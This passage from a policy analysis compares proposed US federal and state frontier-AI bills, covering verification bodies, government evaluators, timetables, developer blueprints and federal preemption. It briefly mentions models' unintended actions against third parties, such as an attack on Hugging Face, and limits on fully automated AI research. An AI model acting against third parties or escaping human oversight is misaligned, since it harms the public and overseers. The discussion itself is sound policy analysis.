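Suppose a company finds that its safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and this meets the standard in its framework. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would still have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

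In California, the company could release the model as long as it described the results honestly. In Illinois, an auditor would confirm that the company had followed its framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier would review the company's work but would have no federal standard to compare the 95% with, so the model would go on sale unless officials thought it dangerous enough to stop. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally, and the model would have to meet a federal standard.

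A verification organisation is a private body that checks developers, usually under some form of government supervision. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, argues that no one can write perfect rules for a technology that moves this fast. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the original FRONTIER Act, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could reward the verifiers that find the most problems, but it could also reward those that are easiest on their clients, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat often were. Holding verifiers responsible for outcomes has the same weakness as suing developers, because neither verifiers nor developers could pay for a catastrophe.

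Government evaluators don't need to please a client. The US nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, and moves them on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would be harder to recruit than nuclear inspectors because developers pay so well for the same skills.

The SAFE AI Act would also be the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that improves AI. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

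Its main weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, almost a year after Illinois's audits begin. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but until then it would have to use its emergency powers without settled criteria, much as the administration did in June.

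The sponsors say they want both strong oversight and due process. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. Maloy, whose support matters most to the bill's chances, states a more modest goal, that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release.

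None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on a bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan, Schiff and Jacobs, but they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

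### What the developers propose

The leading developers also say they want federal rules. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, the day after an executive order on AI security and the same week as the Great American AI Act draft. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met congressional leaders that week. By the summer, all three leading developers had published blueprints. ARI's objection that no proposal required adequate safeguards applied to these too.

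Amodei's November plan goes further, with resident evaluators, power to block training, a waiting period between models and compulsory risk assessments. The SAFE AI Act closely matches most of these measures, but it leaves limits on the pace of development to officials instead of fixing a waiting period. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could bind every company.

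Amodei's plan is consistent with Anthropic's refusal to promise to pause alone, since a binding rule would stop its rivals too. Other executives have made broader appeals. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that in 2027 governments will have to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Supporting a standard is easy before anyone has written it, so a company's reaction to a specific bill, with its deadlines and penalties, will be better evidence of what it wants.

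### One national rule or several?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, but it has so far declined to do this for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump can't override state AI laws by himself, but in December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for a proposal to Congress. In its National Policy Framework, published in March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws on AI development and advised against creating a new body to regulate AI. All three December bills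 would do the opposite on both points.

The case for a single federal rule is reasonable. The dangers that frameworks cover cross state borders, and federal agencies have classified information that a state emergency office lacks. If California sets a strict standard, developers will probably follow it everywhere, so voters in Texas would live under a rule they had no say in. A single rule would also spare companies from having to satisfy several regulators, although the three existing state laws are so similar that doing so currently takes little extra work.

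The dispute is mostly about what states would get in exchange for having their own AI laws blocked. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed this clause. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, in a report carried by ArcaMax.

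In July, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption of state laws made it do more harm than good. Later that month, after the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause and strengthened the audits, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also welcomed the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If the replacements take 18 months, a federal law that displaced state rules on the day it passed could leave developers with fewer duties in the meantime than they had before.

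Other legislators still favour a strong federal rule that replaces the state ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Such a law could protect the public better than SB 53 does, but if a later administration chose not to enforce it, states could do nothing. ARI would accept preemption only on narrow matters, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and only once the federal rules met its conditions.

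A federal minimum avoids this problem because states can add to it. It gives companies less certainty, but Illinois has partly solved this. Its officials can designate federal rules that are at least equivalent to the state's own and include independent audits. A developer that complies with those rules counts as complying with the matching parts of the Illinois act. A company could then follow one set of rules, if Congress passed one that Illinois officials considered strong enough.

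States are still experimenting, which CSIS sees as one of their strengths. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced a package on 7 December that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. Governor Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but his term ends in January, so his successor will decide on the new bills. Newsweek warns that the draft Great American AI Act, if passed as written, could conflict with some of California's new requirements for testing and controlling AI development.
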